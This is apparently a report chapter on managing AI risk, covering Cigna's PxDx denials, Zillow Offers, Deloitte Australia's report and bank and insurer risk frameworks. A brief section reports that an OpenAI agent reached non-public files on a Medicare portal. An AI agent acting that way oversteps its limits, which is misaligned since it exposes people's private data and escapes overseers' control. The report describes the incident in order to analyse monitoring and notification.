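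Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, checks some bills with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient has had a test, software compares the code for the test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test medically necessary. Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Those payments are automated decisions, whereas the denials are, at least formally, recommendations. When the codes don't match, the software proposes a denial, which a medical director (a doctor employed to review claims) has to approve.

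Former employees and Cigna's lawyers disagree about what the doctors could see, but neither describes the doctors opening patients' medical files. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published an account based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said that medical directors saw no patient records. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna's lawyers wrote that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

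According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials at once took ten seconds. Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other figure in the scheduling report.

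The doctor's review was the control that should have caught wrong denials, and insurance rules in many states require it. But a full review was expensive. Former executives said that a denial processed the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often just paid the claims. Alan Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that making doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

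In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The company acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test. If the former employees are right, managers had designed the process to leave the doctors with almost nothing to do, so the control did not weaken gradually as doctors came to trust the software.

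Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. His case opened the ProPublica article, which brought PxDx to the attention of regulators.

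A congressional committee then asked Cigna for documents. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. That figure covers only appealed requests for approval before treatment, so it cannot be used as an error rate for PxDx.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage, a court generally assumes that the patients' allegations are true. The court dismissed the claims for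 unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Relying on Cigna's uncontested evidence, it also found that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

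How much the denials cost patients is also unclear. Many of the 300,000 denials may have been correct under the patients' plans. Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra after a PxDx denial, because doctors in its network should not bill them. Muney said the process had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars", while Cigna says any savings go to its clients, such as employers.

Cigna also denies that PxDx involves algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. In a press release, Cigna (2023) called it "a simple process". In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure. Cigna is probably right that PxDx involves no artificial intelligence or machine learning, since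 ProPublica also describes a list that people drew up, with nothing learned from data. A doctor who wanted to know why the software had proposed a denial could have looked at the list. The failure, if a court finds one, was that nobody had time to question a recommendation that was easy to understand.

### Zillow's house purchases

Through its Zillow Offers business, the American property website Zillow used to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them. To make money, it had to predict what each home would sell for some months later. The court's *Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises the account of shareholders who sued the company. They say that Zillow at first set its offers by combining an algorithm's output with input from specialist pricing analysts. The analysts could compare the algorithm's figure with their own knowledge of the market,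 but neither they nor the algorithm could observe the future selling price.

Zillow's managers had publicly praised the technology. Chief executive Rich Barton credited improvements in 2020 to "the machines getting smarter", according to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an earlier ruling in the same case by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. In February 2021 the company began giving owners in some markets an initial offer through its automated valuation, the Zestimate.

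The shareholders say that managers then overrode the algorithm. Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors, so it allegedly started a programme called Project Ketchup, which added across-the-board increases, or "overlays", to its offer prices. Midpage, a legal research service, puts the alleged increases at 4% to 8%.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, more than three purchases for each sale. The trade magazine Builder gives 3,036 sales.

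Two controls should have limited the damage. The first was the analysts, who could have stopped the company from paying too much for a particular home, but an increase applied to every offer would have undone their work. The second was sales, because Zillow could learn from a disappointing price that it should bid less. However, Zillow (2021) reported in its quarterly results that a shortage of renovation and resale capacity had delayed sales, so it learned later what its homes were worth.

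The trouble became public over a few weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow first blamed a labour shortage. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that the company was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, and the next day Zillow said it would close Zillow Offers.

Reported figures for the loss differ because they measure different things. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, for a total of $544 million to $569 million. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, including the write-down. The Inquirer's figure of more than $380 million matches a measure that excludes interest and some other costs. Zillow also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

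Barton explained that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Zillow added that growing to a profitable size would have taken too much capital and made its earnings too volatile, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, blamed the pandemic. "COVID broke our models," she said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

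A rough calculation shows that the shareholders' explanation is plausible. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes bought that quarter. The homes offered to investors were priced at an average of $400,000, and an overlay of 4% to 8% on that price is $16,000 to $32,000. Overlays on every purchase could therefore account for between half of the write-down and all of it. But Zillow may not have applied overlays to every home, and a forecast that was 8% too high would have produced the same loss without them. The court let most of the lawsuit proceed and later allowed the shareholders to sue as a class, but neither ruling decided who was right.

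If the shareholders are right, the managers showed the opposite of automation bias by rejecting the algorithm's prices on a large scale and always in the same direction. The errors would have been highly correlated because every offer carried the same increase.

### Deloitte Australia's references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge.

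In a corrected version issued later, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, through a Microsoft service. Language models are known to invent references, so the model is the likely source of the errors. Deloitte did not publicly confirm this, and told reporters that it had resolved the matter with its client.

A false reference looks just like a real one on the page, but the staff who worked on the report could have found the problem without understanding the model. Searching for the cited book in a library catalogue takes about a minute. Deloitte's review before delivery should have caught the errors, and the department could have caught them when it accepted the report, but neither did so before publication.

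Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, recognised the problem when he saw a book attributed to a colleague. He was familiar with her work and knew she had not written it. Rudge alerted the press, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August.

Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. But Rudge noticed that the corrected version often replaced one false reference with several real ones, and he took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, the false references were a symptom of a more serious fault, because the department had paid for conclusions based on evidence and did not get them.

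### An agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI testified about the incident in October, so the company must have discovered it no more than about four months after it happened.

The two dates do not show how much of that time went to discovering the incident and how much to notifying the Australian authorities. Slow discovery would point to weak monitoring of the agent. Slow notification would mean that OpenAI knew about the problem while the people responsible for the files did not, and so could not protect them. A person can reject a recommendation before it causes harm, but once an agent has acted, the organisation has to rely on finding out quickly and telling those affected.

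### What went wrong in each case

One way to compare the cases is to ask whether each failure would still have happened if the system had been fully understandable, if staff had checked its output properly, or if there had been no AI at all.

| Case | With an understandable system | With proper checking | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Yes, the list was already understandable | Less likely, as doctors could have caught wrong denials | Yes, if Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI |
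| Zillow | Probably, since nobody could see future prices | Depends on whether the forecast or the overlays caused the loss | Possibly, since people also overpay in a rising market |
| Deloitte | Probably, if nobody looked up the references | No, a catalogue search would have exposed them | Unlikely in this form |
| Medicare portal | Not known | Not known | No, an agent was the actor |

Human reliance mattered most at Deloitte. Its staff could easily have verified the output but evidently did not. The model made the error more likely, but any research team should verify its work, with or without AI.

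Cigna's case also involves reliance, but the company's managers created the conditions for it. A clerk working from a printed list could have produced the same denials, only more slowly. With software, Cigna could afford to reject claims it had previously paid because they were not worth the cost of reviewing.

Zillow is the hardest to classify. Its forecasts were uncertain, which is different from being opaque. An analyst who understood every calculation in the model would still not have known what a house would sell for in six months. Buying three times as many homes as it sold was an ordinary business risk that a company could also take with prices set entirely by people.

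Opacity was not the main cause of any of the first three failures. This supports the view that existing risk frameworks are adequate, since ordinary auditors could have asked how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, how quickly Zillow's stock of homes was growing, or whether anyone had checked Deloitte's footnotes. The support would be stronger if these cases were typical.

### Why public cases cannot give a failure rate

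Each of the first three cases came to light because of its particular circumstances. Cigna denied a claim from a doctor, van Terheyden, who was willing to appeal twice. If he had paid the $350, his denial would have looked like any other closed file. Zillow was a listed company that had to report its losses every quarter. Deloitte's report was public, and one of its readers happened to know the supposed author of a book. Similarly, Air Canada's chatbot became well known because a passenger took the airline to a tribunal over the chatbot's wrong advice.

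Selection of this kind can distort even a simple comparison of causes. Suppose 100 organisations suffer serious failures because nobody can follow a system's reasoning, and another 100 because staff stop checking its output. Outsiders can spot a fake reference or a 1.2-second review fairly easily, so perhaps 20% of the checking failures become public. A hidden fault in a model is harder to prove, so perhaps only 2% of the opacity failures do. The public would then see 20 checking failures and two opacity failures, and might conclude that opacity hardly matters, although both causes were equally common.

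The number of organisations that use AI without serious trouble is also missing. Four failures among ten organisations would be far more alarming than four among a million. News coverage also grows with public interest in AI, so a rise in reported incidents may reflect more failures, more use of AI, or more journalists looking for failures.

Public cases are still good evidence of how a failure can happen. The Cigna case shows that, whether or not this is common, an organisation can have a doctor sign every denial while leaving the doctor almost no time to decide. To find out how often the denials were wrong, Cigna would need the same blind check of a random sample as the invented insurer. A sample of 400 would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

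## What the standard risk process misses and how it is being revised

The insurer could learn from a blind sample how often it wrongly denies claims, but nothing in its risk register would prompt a manager to order one. The register has one entry for the tool, held by the head of data, and another for handler mistakes, held by the head of claims. Both entries can be up to date while the handlers and the tool together make more mistakes than the tool would make alone.

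The trouble can start at any step of the ERM cycle, and for most steps somebody has proposed a repair.

### Looking for events

Managers usually fill a risk register with events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a data breach. People notice when such an event happens, and one department normally deals with it. A wrong denial is harder to list. The tool misreads a file, a handler with two minutes to review it confirms the recommendation, and the customer gives up. No equipment has failed and nobody has broken a rule, so people in a workshop on what could stop the department's work would probably not mention it.

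Analysts can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards of this kind. They identify actions that could be unsafe in some circumstances, even when every part of the system works. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the researchers who thought Perrow too pessimistic, developed the method for complex engineered systems. She and John Thomas explain it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

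Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. Here, the losses are a customer with a valid claim going unpaid and the insurer paying a claim it does not owe. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each person or machine gets back. The tool sends a recommendation to the claims handler, and the letter goes out once she confirms it. Her supervisor sets how long she has for each claim and sees a monthly count of how often she disagrees with the tool. The provider updates the tool and may retrain it on confirmed decisions. The diagram shows that a wrongly refused customer can tell the handler about her mistake only by appealing.

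Next, the analysts take each action in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action of confirming a denial, the list might look like this:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The handler overrules a correct denial, and the insurer pays for damage that the policy excludes |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The handler confirms a denial for gradual damage although the plumber's report describes a burst pipe |
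| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The handler confirms the denial before the plumber's report reaches the file |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | Handlers keep confirming denials for water damage after a cold spell has made the tool unreliable |

The last row suits continuous actions, such as braking, better than single clicks, so the analysts have to consider a series of confirmations.

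Finally, the analysts work out why someone would act in each of these ways. A handler might confirm the denial in the burst-pipe case because she assumes the tool used the plumber's report, when it used only the photographs. Or she might know about the report but want to avoid another disagreement on her record. The analysts then examine her supervisor in the same way. Cutting the time for each claim is unsafe if agreement with the tool has risen only because handlers have stopped checking. Neither the head of data nor the head of claims would likely list that hazard, since it involves both the tool and the staff.

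Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything older methods found in comparisons, and more. They developed the method themselves, and most of the comparisons come from engineering, so its value in a claims department is unproven. STPA also produces long lists of hazards and, by design, doesn't estimate their probabilities, so a committee that can afford only three new controls still has to decide which hazards matter most.

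### Rating the risk on a grid

Most committees would make that decision with a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Cox showed that even a risk matrix with two rows and two columns can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the insurer calls a likelihood high above 50% and a loss high above £500,000. A risk with a 40% chance of costing £350,000 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. A risk with a 10% chance of costing £650,000 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium. But the "low" risk has the larger expected loss, £140,000 compared with £65,000. Cox also showed that when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse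 decisions than choosing at random.

He also pointed out that a matrix leaves out what each control costs and how much it would reduce the risk, so it cannot show where to spend money. The ratings are also subjective, because somebody has to choose one word or number to describe an uncertain loss.

This last problem arises with the AI tool. One manager might say that wrong decisions happen every day (5 out of 5 for likelihood) and that each costs little (1 out of 5 for impact), for a score of 5. Another might think of the bad month, when a cold spell causes 2,000 extra wrong decisions. If one month in ten is bad, the chance of at least one bad month in a year is about 72%, so she scores likelihood and impact at 4 each, for a score of 16. Both managers are describing the same handlers and tool, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

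Defenders of the matrix say it is mainly useful for getting people to talk. In *Performing Risk and the Project* (2013), Silvia Jordan, Lene Jørgensen and Hermann Mitterhofer studied a joint project in the Norwegian oil industry and found that risk maps helped people from different organisations discuss the project and build confidence in its progress. Nijs Jan Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), accepts many of the criticisms but thinks better scales would reduce the harm.

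This defence is partly right. If the two managers compare their scores of 5 and 16, they will discover that they had different risks in mind, which is worth an hour of a committee's time. But they will not learn from the discussion how many wrong decisions the department makes. The insurer could keep the grid for the meeting and record beside it the number of wrong decisions in an average month and in a bad one.

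### Counting review as a control

Organisations often rate a risk twice, once without its controls and once with them. The insurer might score wrong recommendations at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, then lower the likelihood to 2 because a handler reviews every claim. The score falls from 16 to 8, usually without anyone measuring what the review achieves.

Suppose the committee means that review halves the number of wrong decisions, from 500 a month to 250. Handlers who wrongly overrule 2% of correct recommendations add 190 mistakes of their own. To reach 250, they must therefore catch 88% of the tool's errors, missing no more than 60. At the 30% catch rate assumed earlier, review increases the number of wrong decisions, so the committee has moved the rating in the wrong direction.

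An internal auditor may not notice, because auditors often test a control by looking for evidence that somebody carried it out. Every claim file contains the handler's name and the time of her click. Cigna's process also required a doctor to approve each denial, so an auditor who looked only for the approvals would have found them.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) contains a version of this mistake. One of its sample metrics for AI that produces judgements and forecasts is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which can reach 100% even if reviewers read nothing before signing. Other parts of the guidance are much better. It recommends treating AI outputs as claims that need validation, lists automation bias as a risk, and advises periodic checks of how effectively people operate controls.

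COSO also says that, for financial reporting, management relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control works. If software matches accounting entries to documents, a manager relies on it when she approves the match from the output alone, but not when she matches all or a sample of the entries again herself. Similarly, a claims handler who confirms a denial from her screen relies on the tool, while one who reads the plumber's report has checked the claim herself. The insurer could borrow this distinction, since its register lists both as "human review".

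The fix is for the insurer to give review no credit in the risk register until it has measured how well review works, and then to record the catch rate, the false-override rate and the date of the test. Some registers would immediately show higher risk, so managers will probably resist the change.

### Reviewing a tool that changes

Quarterly or annual reviews rely on the risk staying much the same between them. COSO recommends updating the risk register whenever an AI model, its sources of information or its settings change, and assessing the change before it affects operations. If a provider controls these changes, the contract may need to require notice of them.

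In one of its illustrative cases, a legal team used AI to extract clauses from contracts, and an update to the provider's text-scanning software made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a fault of this kind could go unnoticed for almost three months.

Notice of changes would not help in the insurer's bad month, when only the weather changes. Suppose an experienced handler decides 20 new claims a day without seeing the recommendations, and the insurer raises an alarm if three or more of her decisions differ from the department's. If she is always right, and 3.4% of the department's decisions are wrong in an ordinary month, the alarm will sound needlessly on about 3% of days, or once every seven weeks. On the first day of a cold spell, when 23.4% are wrong, it has an 88% chance of sounding.

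At 20 minutes a claim, these checks take one person nearly all of every working day. A month of checks, about 400 claims, estimates the error rate only to within roughly two percentage points, so a gradual decline in the handlers' attention could take many months to show. Scheduled reviews are still useful for slow changes like this if somebody brings the accumulated results.

### The McGrath survey and its proposed repair

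McGrath and colleagues supported their case against fixed review cycles with a survey of how American organisations manage the ethical risks of AI. They recruited people through Prolific, an online research panel company, and received 2,047 responses to a screening questionnaire. For the main survey, they invited 277 respondents who had some responsibility for AI in organisations that had at least 100 employees and were developing AI systems. They received 206 valid responses.

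Of the 206 organisations, 150 managed AI risks through their technology risk processes and 75 through ERM, including 33 that used both. Four used some other process, such as a review board, and 13 had no structured approach. Larger organisations were not clearly more likely to use ERM for AI.

From these and other answers, McGrath and colleagues identified four gaps in ERM. The survey supports some of them better than others.

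| Gap | Evidence from the survey | How well it supports the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations do not turn ethical principles into daily practice | About 70% had documented their principles, but only 62 of the 206 monitored or enforced the resulting practices | Directly |
| AI risks need monitoring in real time | 44 of 105 people put poor accuracy or reliability among their three greatest worries, and lack of human control came next | Weakly, because a worry about accuracy does not show that reviews come too late |
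| ERM concentrates on economic risks over ethical ones | Respondents also hoped AI would improve reputation and customer trust | Weakly, because these are hopes about benefits |
| Organisations that find a problem have no remedy ready | They used varied processes, and only 33 combined ERM with technology risk processes | Weakly, because it does not show how long they took to find a remedy |

The claim about real-time monitoring matters most for the insurer, but it is based mainly on the argument that AI systems and their surroundings change between reviews, and the survey did not test that argument. Even the survey's ranking of worries comes from only about half the sample, because the researchers replaced an unclear question after the first 100 responses.

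The proposed revision adds three components to ordinary ERM. A monitoring component would track the AI system's behaviour, its outcomes, and outside events such as new laws and AI incidents at other organisations. When it detected a possible risk, it would alert a risk assessment tool, which would help the relevant business and technical staff rate that risk alongside the organisation's other risks. A reference database would link each kind of risk to remedies that have worked elsewhere.

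An example based on a real controversy shows how the process works. Campaigners objected to a web conferencing company's plan to detect users' emotions. In the example, another company uses similar software. The monitoring component finds a report of the controversy in a public database of AI incidents and raises an alert. Staff assess how well they have tested their own software and whether they could explain its use. They find in the reference database that a recruitment company has removed a similar feature, and they decide whether to do the same or to explain the software's decisions better.

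This would help the insurer if another company's claims tool made headlines, but it would help less with the insurer's own handlers, because none of the three components measures how well people check the output. The monitoring component could detect a rise in wrong denials only if somebody was already counting them.

Two focus groups of experienced managers broadly supported the design and suggested changes, but no organisation had put the full design into operation. The survey sample did not match the mix of American organisations by size, and the 2024 paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. The survey also predates McGrath's 2022 doctoral dissertation, in which the study first appeared, so it describes practice before generative AI spread through offices.

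### How banks validate their models

Banks had detailed procedures for checking models long before most other companies needed them. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called on banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers and to review it at least once a year. Toye Scott and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that the number of models at large financial institutions was growing by 10% to 25% a year.

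On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

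Under SR 26-2, validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. For models that are hard to interpret, the validators may compare the results with another model's.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for signs that changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable.

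The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. Banks should consider their models together, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Even if a supplier will not disclose its code, the bank remains responsible for testing the product and monitoring its results.

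Much of this would suit the insurer's claims tool, but a bank could not apply SR 26-2 directly to such a tool. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The Federal Reserve says banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems. The guidance also excludes fixed rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a bank could leave out a process like Cigna's list of codes.

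Commentators are divided over the exclusion of generative AI from the most detailed guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article published in American Banker in June 2026, argues that the agencies left out these tools, the newest and least predictable, because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that banks still have to govern them.

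Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 deals mostly with the model itself. It mentions people as developers, validators and users whose feedback can improve the model. The guidance says that even a sound model can create high risk if people misuse it, but it does not recommend testing how often people notice the model's mistakes. A validator who followed the guidance closely could correctly report that the insurer's tool has an error rate of 5% without learning that the department's error rate is 5.4%.

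### What the supervisors did next

In April, the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By June, examiners were asking about human oversight and whether banks could shut a system down, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. They were relying on existing frameworks instead of writing new rules. By October, they were also asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and whether banks could audit AI agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

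On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued its examiners a framework on "Super Intelligence", the term that replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal use after an October executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI can change a bank's existing credit, compliance and operational risks. The framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

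The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could happen if the system fails, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move customers' money may need tighter controls than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative scoring method based on a decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, and whether the bank can trace an output to a reason that satisfies its legal duties. Real-time credit decisions fall into the highest of four tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting falls into the second.

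That difference makes sense if the underwriter does some checking. If she approves nearly everything the system recommends, the bank has placed an effectively automated decision in a lower tier because a person's name is on it. The OCC's framework partly addresses this. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene in higher-consequence uses. Asking this about a handler who has two minutes for each claim would come close to identifying the problem. Steptoe adds that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if updates or new instructions can change its behaviour.

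The OCC has also relaxed its schedule for model validation. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that small banks do not have to validate every year if a different frequency suits their risks. This could free staff to check models when something changes, or it could just mean fewer checks.

Supervisors outside the United States have made different choices. Canada's Guideline E-23, published in 2025 and due to take effect in May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, without the American exception for generative AI. The European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion in 2025 that insurers should provide for human oversight, among other measures, in proportion to the risk. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that year covering generative AI and AI agents.

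### Guidance from COSO, NIST and ISO

Outside banking, organisations can choose from several voluntary frameworks. COSO published its guidance on generative AI in February 2026, applying its framework for internal control, which is separate from its ERM framework. It groups uses of AI into eight types according to what the system does:

- collecting data
- cleaning and combining data
- processing transactions
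- coordinating tasks
- making judgements and forecasts
- monitoring activity
- finding and summarising information
- working with a person through a chat interface

Each type has its own risks, controls and sample metrics, and each system should have a named owner with the authority to change it.

COSO lists automatic insurance claims processing as an example of transaction processing, but the insurer's tool also summarises documents and makes judgements. The controls for transaction processing are the most useful. They include sending uncertain cases to a person, tracking how often staff override or reverse the AI, and periodically redoing the work by hand. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but the leading models' errors are too correlated for a second model to be a reliable check.

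The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, dividing the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. McGrath and colleagues note that NIST treats AI systems as socio-technical, with risks that can come from how an organisation uses them. Under the framework, organisations should define and assess their processes for human oversight and for keeping operators proficient. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "human-AI configuration" as a separate risk, a category that includes automation bias and excessive reliance.

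ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, adapts the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI. It adds guidance on where AI risks come from, including a lack of transparency and the level of automation. An insurer that already uses ISO 31000 could adopt it with little disruption, but would keep the same risk management cycle and much the same risk register.

| Guidance | The model | The person | The joint system |
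|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Validation and monitoring | Expertise of validators; feedback from users | Misuse of a sound model |
| OCC framework | Testing and monitoring | Practical ability to intervene | Degree of human oversight affects the risk tier |
| COSO | Accuracy, drift and changes | Training and competence | Automation bias, overrides and reliance on outputs |
| NIST framework | Measurement throughout the system's life | Proficiency of operators | Risks from human-AI interaction |
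| ISO/IEC 23894 | Sources of risk in the technology | Roles within the general risk process | Level of automation |

NIST comes closest to assessing the joint system. An organisation could reasonably measure a catch rate under its framework, but it could also do no more than hold a training course and write an oversight policy. COSO supplies more of the practical controls, but it offers sign-off as a measure of review, and a catch rate would be much more informative.

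### Whether the fault lies in ERM or its use

Many practitioners would say the insurer simply has a bad risk register. Neither ISO 31000 nor COSO's ERM framework limits an entry to a single event or prevents two managers from sharing information about one risk. ISO 31000 already says organisations should respond to change in good time. COSO calls its internal control framework a durable foundation for governing generative AI, provided organisations apply it with an understanding of how the technology differs. The OCC showed similar confidence in existing risk management when it decided not to create a separate category of AI risk.

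The McGrath survey supports this view more strongly than the paper suggests. Only 75 of the 206 organisations used ERM for AI risks, and 115 relied on technology risk processes alone. If AI ethics went badly in those 115, ERM cannot have been the cause, because they did not use it for AI risks. The failures at Cigna, Zillow and Deloitte Australia also involved matters that an ordinary auditor could have investigated with existing methods.

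Toye Scott and colleagues take a middle position: they want organisations to keep model risk management within ERM but to move away from measurement and compliance for their own sake. They argue that success will depend on the roles and incentives of the people who work with the models. For example, if an insurer counts every disagreement against its handlers, changing the framework would not fix that incentive problem.

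The defenders are right that the insurer does not need to replace ERM, but their argument is less persuasive when they attribute every failure to poor application. If a framework accepts either a measured catch rate or reviewers' signatures as evidence of human review, an organisation can follow it and still not know whether its main control works. Calling this "poor application" is accurate but does not help the next organisation avoid it. General frameworks cannot specify everything, but requiring organisations to measure how well human reviewers catch errors before counting the review as a control would be a small addition.

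Critics have not proved their case either, because no study has compared organisations that use continuous monitoring or joint risk entries with similar ones that use an ordinary register. The extra work costs money and would not be justified for a tool that suggests meeting times. A sensible insurer would start with the tools that can refuse people money or care, which would also fit the OCC's emphasis on consequences.

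### The insurer's new register entry

The insurer can make most of these fixes in its existing register by replacing the two separate entries with one for the joint system. Like the insurer's other figures, these are illustrative, and the board would have to set the limits.

| Field | New entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Handlers and the claims tool together wrongly deny valid claims or pay invalid ones |
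| Owner | Head of claims, with authority to suspend the tool. The head of data must tell her about any change to it |
| Unsafe actions | Confirming a denial that the file contradicts; confirming before all the evidence has arrived; cutting review time because agreement has risen |
| Size | 540 wrong decisions in an average month; about 2,340 in a bad one |
| Rating | Likelihood 4 of 5, impact 4 of 5, both before and after review |
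| Human review | Catch rate 30%, false-override rate 2%, with the date of the last test. No credit until the catch rate exceeds 38% |
| Other controls | Two-day hold on denial letters; nightly test on 500 closed claims; 20 new claims a day decided without the tool |
| Immediate review if | The provider plans a change; the nightly results shift; three or more of the day's 20 claims differ; managers change staffing or the time for each claim |
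| Scheduled review | Every quarter, including error rates for different groups of customers |
| If the tool is suspended | 24 trained handlers, some on loan from other departments, decide claims by hand. The insurer holds a trial twice a year |

The old entry reported a lower risk score to the committee because somebody reviewed each claim. The new one shows that this review currently adds 40 mistakes a month, so the head of claims has to improve it, replace it or explain why the insurer should keep paying for it.

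## Who answers for a decision made with AI

The insurer's new register entry makes the head of claims the owner of the risk that the handlers and the tool together make a wrong decision. The owner has to manage that risk, but the entry doesn't settle who must explain a wrong decision to the customer, who deserves blame for it, or who pays.

In the earlier example of the leak under the kitchen sink, the tool recommended denying the £3,800 claim because it classed the damage as gradual, and the handler confirmed the denial within her two minutes. When the customer complained, someone opened the plumber's report for the first time and saw that it described a burst pipe. The insurer then learned that the provider had replaced the model a week earlier without telling it, and that the new version treated stained wood as a sign of a slow leak. The handler's supervisor had set the two-minute limit,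 and the board had approved the tool after seeing good test results for the old version.

### Reasons, blame and money

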